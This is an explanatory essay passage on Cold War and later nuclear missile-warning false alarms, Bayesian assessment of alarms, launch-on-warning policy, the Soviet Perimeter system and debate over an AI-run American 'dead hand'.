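The case for the change is reasonable. Digital equipment has advantages over ageing analogue controls, and a backup that adds little safety also adds cost and more parts that can fail. But the same guidance says that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are. A risk estimate can still show that a failure would do little harm, or that operators would have plenty of time to respond. It is much less persuasive if it depends on the software being very unlikely to fail.

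The use of two protection systems in reactors is also hard to transfer to weapons. Either system can shut down a reactor by itself, and an unnecessary shutdown is usually tolerable. If either of two computers could launch a missile by itself, adding the second would make a mistaken launch more likely. Designers would have to require a launch signal from both, and a fault that made both send one by mistake would defeat that safeguard.

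## False alarms in nuclear missile warning

American missile-warning procedures call for two different kinds of sensor to agree before officers treat an attack as confirmed, whereas either of two different systems alone can shut down a reactor. The United States and the Soviet Union both had many false alarms during the Cold War, and the best-documented ones came from very different faults.

### From a missile's flame to a conference call

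A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites can detect the heat of its engines within seconds of launch, and computers turn the data into a usable warning within minutes. As Borning explained in 1987, American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could pick up the missile about halfway through its flight.

A satellite senses heat, and a radar detects solid objects by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. Engineers call the use of both dual phenomenology. A natural heat source that resembles a rocket engine in satellite data should produce no radar echo. But waiting for the radar uses up half of the missile's flight time, and officers have much less time if the missile comes from a submarine near the coast. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, puts the warning time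 for such launches from one 1960s radar system at three to seven minutes.

The US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described how a warning reached the people who had to assess it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Data went to four command posts:

- NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, under a mountain in Colorado
- Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles
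- the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon
- the Pentagon centre's backup in Maryland

The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent their data directly to all four. The other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results.

If the data were ambiguous or suggested a threat, duty officers at the four posts began a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, who could order steps to protect the forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would include the president. Nobody had called one by October 1980, when Hart and Goldwater reported.

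Missile display conferences were the first stage, and most were routine. In 1979 officers held 1,544 of them, about four a day, for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. They went on to a threat assessment conference only four times in those eighteen months.

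Most of this work was needed because the sensors were so sensitive. The satellites' data had to be compared with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches, and other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. Less sensitive satellites would have led to fewer conferences but might have missed a launch. NORAD spokesmen estimated that its computers and communications equipment also produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before June 1980.

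### How much one alarm proves

An officer who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is that an attack is really under way. The chance can be tiny even with a very good sensor, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms. Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability, shows how to calculate it. Write *a* for the chance of an attack in any given hour, *d* for the chance that the sensor detects an attack, and *f* for the chance of a false alarm in an hour without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

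*ad* ÷ (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

The figures that follow are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the hourly chance of an attack is one in 10 million, the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, or about once every fourteen months. In 10 billion hours there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990. It would also give about a million false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

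990 ÷ 1,000,990 ≈ 0.1 per cent

Now add a second sensor with the same figures, and suppose that the two give false alarms independently. Both would detect about 980 of the attacks, but they would give false alarms in the same hour only about 100 times. When both sound, the chance of a real attack is

980 ÷ 1,080 ≈ 91 per cent

Finally, suppose that once in 100,000 hours a single fault makes both sensors appear to report an attack, perhaps because their data pass through the same computer. This adds 100,000 joint false alarms, and the chance falls to

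980 ÷ 101,080 ≈ 1 per cent

A fault that occurs about once in eleven years removes nearly all the benefit of the second sensor, as shared failures did with the tank's pressure sensors. Officers can recover much of that benefit by checking each sensor directly instead of relying on the shared computer. Such checks helped officers recognise the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

### The moon and other real objects

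As Wright (2015) recounts in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, on 5 October 1960 NORAD's new warning radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated with 99.9 per cent certainty that a massive Soviet attack was under way. The radar had detected the moon, which, according to *BMEWS*, an account of the Thule station, was rising directly in line with one of its beams.

A radar echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, roughly a hundred times as long as an echo from a missile within the radar's range. The radar had sent out more pulses by then, so the system probably treated a late echo of one pulse as a quick echo of a later one. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on runways and a telephone call to an engineer at home, but NORAD soon understood that the alarm was false.

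Borning points out that nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should behave. The fault was in the requirements, and the figure of 99.9 per cent could not account for an explanation the designers had left out. Officers also could not check the radar against warning satellites, because the United States did not yet have any.

Real objects also triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar tracked part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported it as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five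 minutes".

On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. The warning system calculated a "fan" of places where each might land. In a memo that day, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom told Brzezinski that one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The missiles were real, so a second sensor could have confirmed the launch without showing that it was harmless.

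### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard. The data came from a simulation for testing NORAD's computers and had somehow reached the live warning system.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation software had "inexplicably" transferred into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Blaming a careless technician does not explain why test data could reach the live displays, which is the more important question.

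A simulated attack is hard to recognise because its designers try to make it realistic. It can also imitate several sensors at once, so their agreement on the screen is weak evidence of a real attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which were not detecting an attack. Satellite data did not confirm any missiles either, and the alert ended after six minutes.

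The Air Force then moved software testing to a separate site. GAO put the cost at $16 million and expected the move to prevent this kind of false alarm, since staff would no longer test on the live system (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981).

Sources disagree about the date of one well-known false alarm. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November 1979. But Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980, when a false alarm began in the middle of the night.

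Soviet officers had made a similar mistake nearly two years before NORAD did. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, collected such cases in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official. He ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and every higher command centre received a warning of a simulated Chinese attack. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, the Soviet system also treated an American missile path that was meant only for calibration as real.

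### Twos among the zeros

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter written that week, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said the count had jumped from 2 to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes into the alarm, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

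NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. They had the same form as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the computer that prepared these messages failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The messages lacked the usual codes that let a receiver detect altered digits.

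The chip was faulty, but the message format and the missing checks were design faults. If only the chip had been replaced, another failure could have caused the same false alarm.

NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. Hart and Goldwater found that officers rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. If the fault had put the same believable number into every message, the lack of sensor detections would have been the only one of these clues left.

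Accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted. Borning says officers cancelled it after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, while Brown's memo says the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Brown's account is probably more reliable, since he wrote it within days of the alarm and timed each step.

NORAD added a program to catch the fault if it recurred and ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce it. The fault recurred on 6 June, the new program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. Technicians could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, but an engineering review concluded that the chip had caused the fault.

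NORAD made lasting repairs to the design by replacing the filler with ordinary test messages, adding error checks, and installing a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the crews at any indication of an attack. Under new instructions, he usually had to first compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors.

### Did Petrov prevent a war?

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellites' command centre, judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. He is often credited with preventing a nuclear war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) states that "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped a retaliatory launch.

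Podvig accepts that Petrov made the right judgement but doubts that so much depended on it. A computer had generated the alarm, and the crew's checks found no malfunction in the equipment or software. The satellite's picture, which the operators could also see, did not confirm a launch. Petrov thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve many more missiles. He also knew that the system, in service for less than a year, had given false alarms before. In terms of Bayes's rule, he started with a low probability of attack and received evidence that a real attack would rarely produce. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misinterpreted the satellite's signal under difficult lighting conditions.

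The alarm apparently went up the chain automatically, through the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, so Petrov was not the only person who could have stopped it. Podvig finds no evidence that the higher command posts were ready to accept the alarm as real, or that the General Staff considered acting on it. If the leaders had acted, their most serious step would have been a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to send a launch order but did not itself order a launch. Under Soviet procedures, they would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

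This correction is persuasive but incomplete. Podvig acknowledges that almost no documents about Soviet accidents are available and that most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The lack of any sign that the General Staff took the alarm seriously is therefore weaker evidence than the procedures, which would have given other people several chances to correct a mistake by Petrov. But the autumn of 1983 was very tense, and a preliminary command would have removed one of the barriers to a launch.

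### The research rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, within view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm. The radar had correctly detected a large rocket. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any launched from the site before, which may have added to the confusion.

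In *Strategic Command and Control*, the Federation of American Scientists gives the dramatic version of what followed. The alarm activated the "nuclear briefcases" of President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, which are portable terminals for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. The three men conferred and followed the rocket on their terminals for about eight minutes, until perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision.

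Yeltsin said he had used the briefcase. Podvig doubts it, because no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day. Some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Yeltsin also had a political reason to make the claim. Tsypkin (2004) writes in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* that control of the briefcase had become a symbol of authority in Russia after the 1991 coup, when the plotters cut off Mikhail Gorbachev from his.

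Early news reports were also unreliable. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian missile defences had shot the rocket down, although there were none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later. Even if the leaders did confer, Podvig notes, they could at most have issued the preliminary command, and no account claims that they did. It therefore seems well established that there was a false alarm, but not that the president was minutes from launching. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

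### Working safeguards or calm times

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980 because people correctly evaluated the machines' errors. Brown assured Carter that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irreversible action. Borning, a much more critical observer, also thought the United States had been far from launching its missiles. The officers had time to notice the computer's errors, and an independent sensor was very unlikely to produce the same error at the same time.

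The political scientist Scott Sagan objected that these alarms might have turned out worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also argued that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape avoided admitting that parts of the system were badly designed. His second point fits the evidence from June 1980 well.

Under Bayes's rule, the same alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, because an attack was already more likely. If the hourly chance of an attack rose to one in 10,000, or a little over 2 per cent in ten days, and the invented figures for two sensors with a shared fault stayed the same, the chance that a joint alarm was real would rise from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Officers would be right to take it far more seriously, yet about one such alarm in eleven would still be false, and they would no longer have the low expectation of war that helped Petrov and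 his American counterparts.

Unrelated events are also harder to dismiss in a crisis. Borning describes the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American headquarters in Europe received reports that unidentified jets were flying over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters were over Syria, a British bomber had been shot down, and a Soviet fleet was moving towards the Mediterranean. The jets were actually a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports would trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack.

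The American precautions of June 1980 could have alarmed the Soviet Union. About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Pentagon officials saw no Soviet response, but they would not rule out that a future false alarm could start a chain of alerts. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

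The record of alarms is too small to show that officers can reliably recognise a false one. They evaluated 147 possible threats in the eighteen months to June 1980 and never mistook one for a real attack. Even if those cases were comparable, the reasoning used for failure-free tests would show, with 99 per cent confidence, only that officers make that mistake in fewer than about one in 32 cases. Most of the cases were probably easy, and none arose while the superpowers were close to war. The record is good evidence that people can catch an isolated fault in quiet times, but very weak evidence that they can catch several at once during a crisis.

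Operators' distrust of their equipment also helped. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed. The others were right, but officers who have learned to ignore false orders may hesitate over a real one. Brown raised the same concern with Carter, telling him that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one. Making the system more reliable would ease that problem, but officers might then be less likely to question its next false alarm.

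Podvig thinks perhaps the most important Soviet protection against false alarms was the decision not to rely on launching before enemy warheads had exploded. This meant an officer could misjudge an alarm, and his superiors could believe him, without the mistake starting a war.

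## Launch on warning and automatic retaliation

Under a launch-on-warning policy, a country launches a retaliatory strike in response to sensor reports of incoming missiles, before any warhead has exploded, so a false alarm can start a war. The alternative is to ride out any attack and retaliate only once there is no doubt that it happened. Some writers use "launch under attack" as a synonym for launch on warning, but Borning notes that others reserve it for a launch on stronger evidence, such as agreement between several sensors or a first explosion.

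### Where thirty minutes go

A country's missiles can escape an attack by land-based missiles only if they leave their silos within the 30 minutes that the attacking missiles are in flight. The table divides up that time. All its figures except the total are rough assumptions.

| Step | Minutes | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and computers process the data | 2 | 2 |
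| Officers assess the warning and confer | 4 | 6 |
| Aides reach the president and brief him | 4 | 10 |
| The president decides | 13 | 23 |
| Staff send the order and crews check that it is genuine | 3 | 26 |
| Crews launch and the missiles get clear | 4 | 30 |

The president has only the minutes left over from the other steps. If he waits for radars to confirm the attack about halfway through the flight, and his aides brief him in the meantime, he has seven or eight minutes before the deadline at minute 23. A missile from a submarine might arrive in 15 minutes or less, and the other steps take 17, so he would have no time to decide. According to Gates's memoirs, Brzezinski believed that a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

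Faster computers can shorten the early steps, but Borning warned that people would have less time to check the computers' output as the volume of data grew and deadlines tightened.

### Why silos create the pressure

A country whose weapons will survive an attack has little reason to hurry. Missiles in underground silos were fairly safe while most attacking warheads were likely to miss by a kilometre or more. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited, gives a formula for how close a warhead must explode to destroy its target:

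*R* = *k* × *q*^(1/3)

Here *R* is the distance in kilometres, *q* is the power of the explosion in megatons, and *k* depends on how strong the target is. For a silo that can withstand 100 atmospheres of pressure, *k* is 0.4, so a one-megaton warhead has to explode within 400 metres.

Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by the distance *D* within which half of its warheads land. Borning gives this as 1,400 metres for an older Soviet missile and 350 metres for a newer one. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that a warhead lands close enough is

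1 − 0.5^((*R*/*D*)²)

One warhead from the older missile would have about a 5.5 per cent chance of destroying the silo, compared with about 60 per cent for one from the newer missile. The designers would have had to make the older bomb 64 times as powerful to get the same improvement from explosive power alone. Two of the newer warheads would destroy the silo about 84 per cent of the time.

Missiles that carried several accurate warheads increased the danger to silos, because one missile could threaten several of them. If the defender launched on warning, the warheads would hit empty silos.

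More accurate missiles did not threaten submarines at sea, and Borning thought a first strike on the silos was far from certain to succeed. But American doctrine required land-based missiles, submarines and bombers each to be able to retaliate. The problem was more serious for the Soviet Union, which kept a larger share of its weapons on land. NATO's Pershing II missiles in Europe would also have reached Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less. The Soviet Union hinted that it might adopt launch on warning in response, though its defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied this in March 1983.

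The Reagan administration added to the pressure that year when it gave up looking for a safer way to base its new MX missile and chose existing silos. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the missiles would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". They refused to say whether the United States was moving towards launching under attack. General Ellis of Strategic Air Command had defended this vagueness in testimony, arguing that an enemy who could not rule out launch on warning always had to plan for it.

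Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, told Congress that American forces were in practice already set up for launch on warning. He attributed this to low confidence that they could absorb an attack and then retaliate. If he was right, stronger silos alone would not have removed the pressure to launch on warning, because command posts and communications also had to survive.

### Garwin's fifty missiles

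The physicist and defence consultant Richard Garwin proposed a limited form of launch under attack. As Borning describes it, the United States would switch the system on only if its submarines became vulnerable. If several infrared satellites then detected a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman missiles would launch with unarmed warheads, which an encrypted command could arm in flight. Planners would settle the response in advance, so the national leadership would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way.

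The arming command was a safety feature. If the alarm proved false, the United States could withhold the command and would still have the rest of its missiles. A broken radio link would also leave the warheads unarmed, so this part of the design was fail-safe. Garwin also discussed a version in which the missiles took off armed and needed a command to disarm them. That version would be fail-deadly, because a broken link would let the strike go ahead.

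Garwin estimated the risk of an accidental launch from the chance that lightning or electrical noise would produce a valid launch code. He calculated that even if the missiles received a thousand random signals a minute, accidental firing would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepts the arithmetic but objects that it covers only one kind of accident, because officials who believe a false warning will send the correct code. They would also be more likely to believe one under Garwin's system, which would rely on satellites without waiting for radar.

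The arming command protects people only if the other country is willing to wait. Borning's most damaging objection is that Soviet officers who saw 50 missiles coming could not know that the warheads were unarmed, and might launch their own before the Americans discovered the mistake.

Borning also expected that a country would activate launch on warning only during crises. He thought such a country would be admitting that its warning system was not fully reliable while planning to depend on it when caution mattered most. False alarms may also be more common in a crisis, because forces on alert create unusual activity for the other side's sensors to detect, and tired officers make more mistakes. This weakens the argument that, by Bayes's rule, an alarm deserves more belief in a crisis because an attack is more likely then.

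### A lawsuit over who decides

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked a federal court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. A district judge dismissed the case in 1984 as a political question, and Johnson appealed. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued at the appeal hearing that a launch on a false warning would start a war without a declaration by Congress, and that the president could not delegate his power to wage war to a computer (*Johnson vs. Weinberger*, hearing transcript, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1985).

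John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether a court should rule on launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He suggested that launching a nuclear missile would be a limited military action, at least in time, and a judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone." Penrose also argued that Congress had approved any launch-on-warning capability by paying for it.

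The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. The vagueness that General Ellis valued as a deterrent therefore also helped prevent a ruling on the policy. Johnson brought another suit, *Johnson v. Secretary of Defense*, which reached the same court on appeal in 1988, and Judge Beezer wrote the opinion. Neither suit produced a ruling against launch on warning.

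Critics sometimes exaggerated the computer's role, but they had identified a real weakness. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* describes a system that would leave the launch decision entirely to machines, though it adds that the version most often considered let the president or his deputy say yes or no. A president with a few minutes and only processed sensor data would have little basis for saying no.

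### American and Russian policy now

The United States still keeps about 400 land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. The Biden administration stated in its 2022 nuclear policy review that the country could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so. In *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, Hayes (2026) summarises American procedures for missile warning, including measures to avoid and manage errors. He calls sharing such procedures between nuclear-armed states a minimum starting point.

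Russia's published policy, first issued in 2020, allows it to use nuclear weapons after reliable data show that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision broadened this to mass launches of other weapons, including cruise missiles and drones, that cross Russia's border.

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the Soviet supreme commander could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system produced a "missile attack" signal. This normally required satellites to detect a launch and radars to confirm it. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order the General Staff's command post to create the signal manually. This interlock could therefore stop one leader from starting a war alone, but a false alarm confirmed by both satellites and radars would release it, allowing leaders who believed the alarm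 to order a launch.

The same chapter lists launch on warning as a main option in Soviet doctrine, which is hard to reconcile with Podvig's later judgement that the Soviet Union did not rely on it. Commanders may have practised launching quickly without intending to do so on doubtful evidence. Both views are uncertain because, according to the chapter's notes, there is almost no public information about the command system.

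People who assess Russian alarms may also have less influence than Petrov did. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that designers removed a visual channel that let satellite operators judge warnings themselves. The designers argued that highly qualified experts had developed the algorithm, while operators had less training and emotion could affect their judgment. Operators can still dispute an automatic warning, but the system sends it without waiting for their approval.

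### When is a launch worth the risk?

Let *P* be the chance that an attack is really under way, *F* the harm of launching in error, and *W* the harm that launching in time would avoid. The expected harm from a mistaken launch is (1 − *P*)*F*, and the expected harm from failing to launch in time is *PW*. A launch is worthwhile only if *PW* is greater than (1 − *P*)*F*, which is the same as

*P* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *W*)

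*W* is smaller than it may seem because it includes only the further harm that a prompt launch could prevent, for example by destroying enemy missiles held back for a later strike. It excludes deaths from warheads already in flight, which retaliatory missiles cannot stop.

Suppose that a mistaken launch would start a war that killed 100 million people, and that a timely launch would save 5 million. The president should launch only if the chance of a real attack is above

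100 ÷ 105 ≈ 95 per cent

With the invented figures used earlier for two sensors with a shared fault, a joint alarm had a 1 per cent chance of being real in quiet times and a 91 per cent chance in a crisis. The president should wait in both cases. If a timely launch would save 20 million people, the threshold for launching falls to 83 per cent, and under the rule he should launch in the crisis, even though one in eleven of these alarms is false.

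If submarines will survive and can carry out the same retaliation an hour later, *W* is close to zero, and even a very convincing alarm does not justify a launch. This supports Garwin's condition that the United States should switch on his system only if its submarines became vulnerable.

The rule treats the decision as now or never, but waiting two minutes for a radar report may be better than either choice. It also assumes that the president knows *P*, but his estimate depends on the same sensors and computers that may be at fault. Nobody could reliably distinguish a 91 per cent chance from a 96 per cent chance in a few minutes.

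A larger omission is how the policy affects an enemy's decisions before any alarm. An enemy might be more tempted to attack a country that always waits, or might strike early because it fears a country that launches quickly. The calculation also depends on whose deaths the president counts. A president who ignored deaths in the enemy country would get different values for *F* and *W*.

### The doomsday machine

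Launch on warning still requires a living leader to give the order. An enemy might hope to kill that leader first, or that survivors would see no point in retaliating, since revenge would not bring anyone back. Automatic retaliation is meant to remove both hopes by launching a strike when preset conditions hold, without a new decision by the national leadership.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn examined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, an imaginary doomsday machine that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn thought the machine would be frightening, persuasive and certain to act, and might be fairly cheap. He still rejected it because nobody could control it and because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people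 too automatically.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) how giving up control can strengthen a threat. If a driver in a game of chicken throws away the steering wheel, only the other driver can prevent the crash. The method works only if the other driver sees this happen and has time to turn. It offers no protection against a false alarm, because no enemy has made a choice that the threat could change.

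Schelling also argued that a threat can work without being certain. If an attack would bring an enemy a gain *G*, retaliation would cost it *C*, and the chance of retaliation is *r*, a calculating enemy has reason to hold back when

*rC* > *G*

If retaliation would do an attacker a hundred times as much harm as the attack would do it good, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent is enough to deter the attack. Raising the chance from 90 to 99 per cent would then add little deterrence but could remove the last person able to stop a mistake. Making retaliation certain is more useful against an enemy who wrongly believes that killing a few leaders would make it almost impossible.

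### What Perimeter does

Soviet planners worried about that kind of attack and built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, in response. Ryabikhin says it entered service in 1986. The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), dates this to early 1985, after a full test in November 1984.

The chapter in Podvig's book lists three conditions for a retaliatory strike without a direct order from the supreme commander:

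- The supreme commander has given permission in advance, probably early in the conflict.
- Equipment confirms that communication with him has been lost.
- Sensors that detect ground shocks and other effects record nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

The central command post or a reserve one can then order a launch with its own codes. If other communications have failed, Perimeter sends the order using command rockets, which broadcast it and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could launch on this signal without any action by their crews.

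This arrangement is much safer against false alarms than launch on warning because it requires an explosion, a condition that neither the moon nor a faulty chip could meet. It also requires a loss of communication, which protects against a seismic sensor that mistakes an earthquake for a bomb, unless the earthquake also cuts the lines. But the conditions do not identify the attacker, and a nuclear accident or a strike by a third country could satisfy the last two.

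Accounts of Perimeter differ mainly in which people they emphasise. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet missile command systems, insisted that it was not fully automatic and that a crew in a protected bunker had to launch the command rockets. Hoffman reports that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic system but kept duty officers in the final step. Blair made Perimeter widely known in the West in 1993 and called it a doomsday machine. He stressed that it could bypass the crews at the missiles, which is compatible with a bunker crew launching the command rockets.

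Under the automatic plan described in the chapter in Podvig's book, the supreme commander could have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, the command rockets would have launched by themselves. Officials recognised that they might be unable to stop the countdown, and by all indications they never deployed this version. Launching the rockets now requires an order from a person at a command post.

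These accounts are less independent than they look. The chapter's notes name Blair and Yarynich among its sources, and Hoffman relied heavily on Yarynich. Their agreement about a human crew is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, though it is still the best available. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* treats Perimeter as a case of a state accepting automatic nuclear use, but that description fits the rejected plan better than the system the Soviet Union apparently deployed.

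Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed claim that Perimeter uses artificial intelligence software, but says its characteristics and capabilities are unknown. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty. Nobody outside the system can check whether Russia has changed the crew's role since the Soviet period.

Having a crew also does not guarantee a careful decision. Officers in a sealed bunker may have only silent radios and a sensor report as evidence, along with advance permission and clear instructions to launch. They could still refuse, unlike an automatic timer.

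### Did Perimeter relieve the pressure to launch early?

Yarynich told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that Perimeter served partly to protect against hasty decisions by Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, because others could still retaliate if the attack was real and he died. If the alarm was false, nothing would happen. In the decision rule, assured retaliation reduces *W*, so the leader needs to be surer of an attack before launching.

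The argument is sound within its limits, and it explains why the Soviet Union might have wanted Perimeter even while keeping it secret. The system could still reassure Soviet leaders, although it could not deter Americans who had never heard of it.

There is little evidence that Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch quickly. It entered service after the false alarm of September 1983, so it cannot explain the restraint shown that night. It existed during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, but no reliable account shows that it influenced anyone's decisions. Russia has also kept the option to launch on warning for about four decades since building Perimeter. Its leaders could have dropped that option if the system had removed the need for a quick launch, although they may have kept it to make an attacker less sure of destroying Russia's missile silos.

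Perimeter can relieve only part of the pressure to launch early. Its command rockets can transmit an order after headquarters is destroyed, but they cannot replace destroyed missiles. Unless Russia has missiles on submarines or mobile launchers that survive the attack, it will still have a reason to launch its vulnerable weapons early.

Activating the system is also risky, because advance permission gives officers at a command post authority they normally lack. If the leaders then lost contact for an ordinary technical reason, one safeguard against a mistaken strike would be gone. The benefit therefore depends on how often activation prevents a hasty launch compared with how often it makes a mistaken one possible, and there are no public data on either.

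Russian officials no longer treat the system as a secret. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, referred to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. The exchange gave Perimeter the publicity that Schelling's argument requires, but it also increased tension and did not improve anyone's ability to recognise a false alarm.

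### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that the United States needed its own dead hand. They worried that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and other new weapons would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and respond. They thought modernising communications might not solve this, because human decisions also took time. They proposed considering an artificial intelligence system that could detect an attack and direct American forces according to responses chosen in advance. They made the case again in 2024.

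Their proposal goes further than Perimeter as most accounts describe it. The system would act on detection, at a speed meant to beat the incoming weapons, so it would combine automatic retaliation with launch on warning. It would lack the safeguard of waiting for a nuclear explosion. Their concern about time is still reasonable, because the time budget above leaves no room for a presidential decision if a missile arrives in 15 minutes.

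Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, publicly rejected the idea in 2019. He strongly supported military uses of AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control. Other critics pointed out that American submarines can retaliate after an attack, which reduces the need to respond quickly. Lowther and McGiffin's best answer is that surviving submarines are useless if nobody alive can send them an order.

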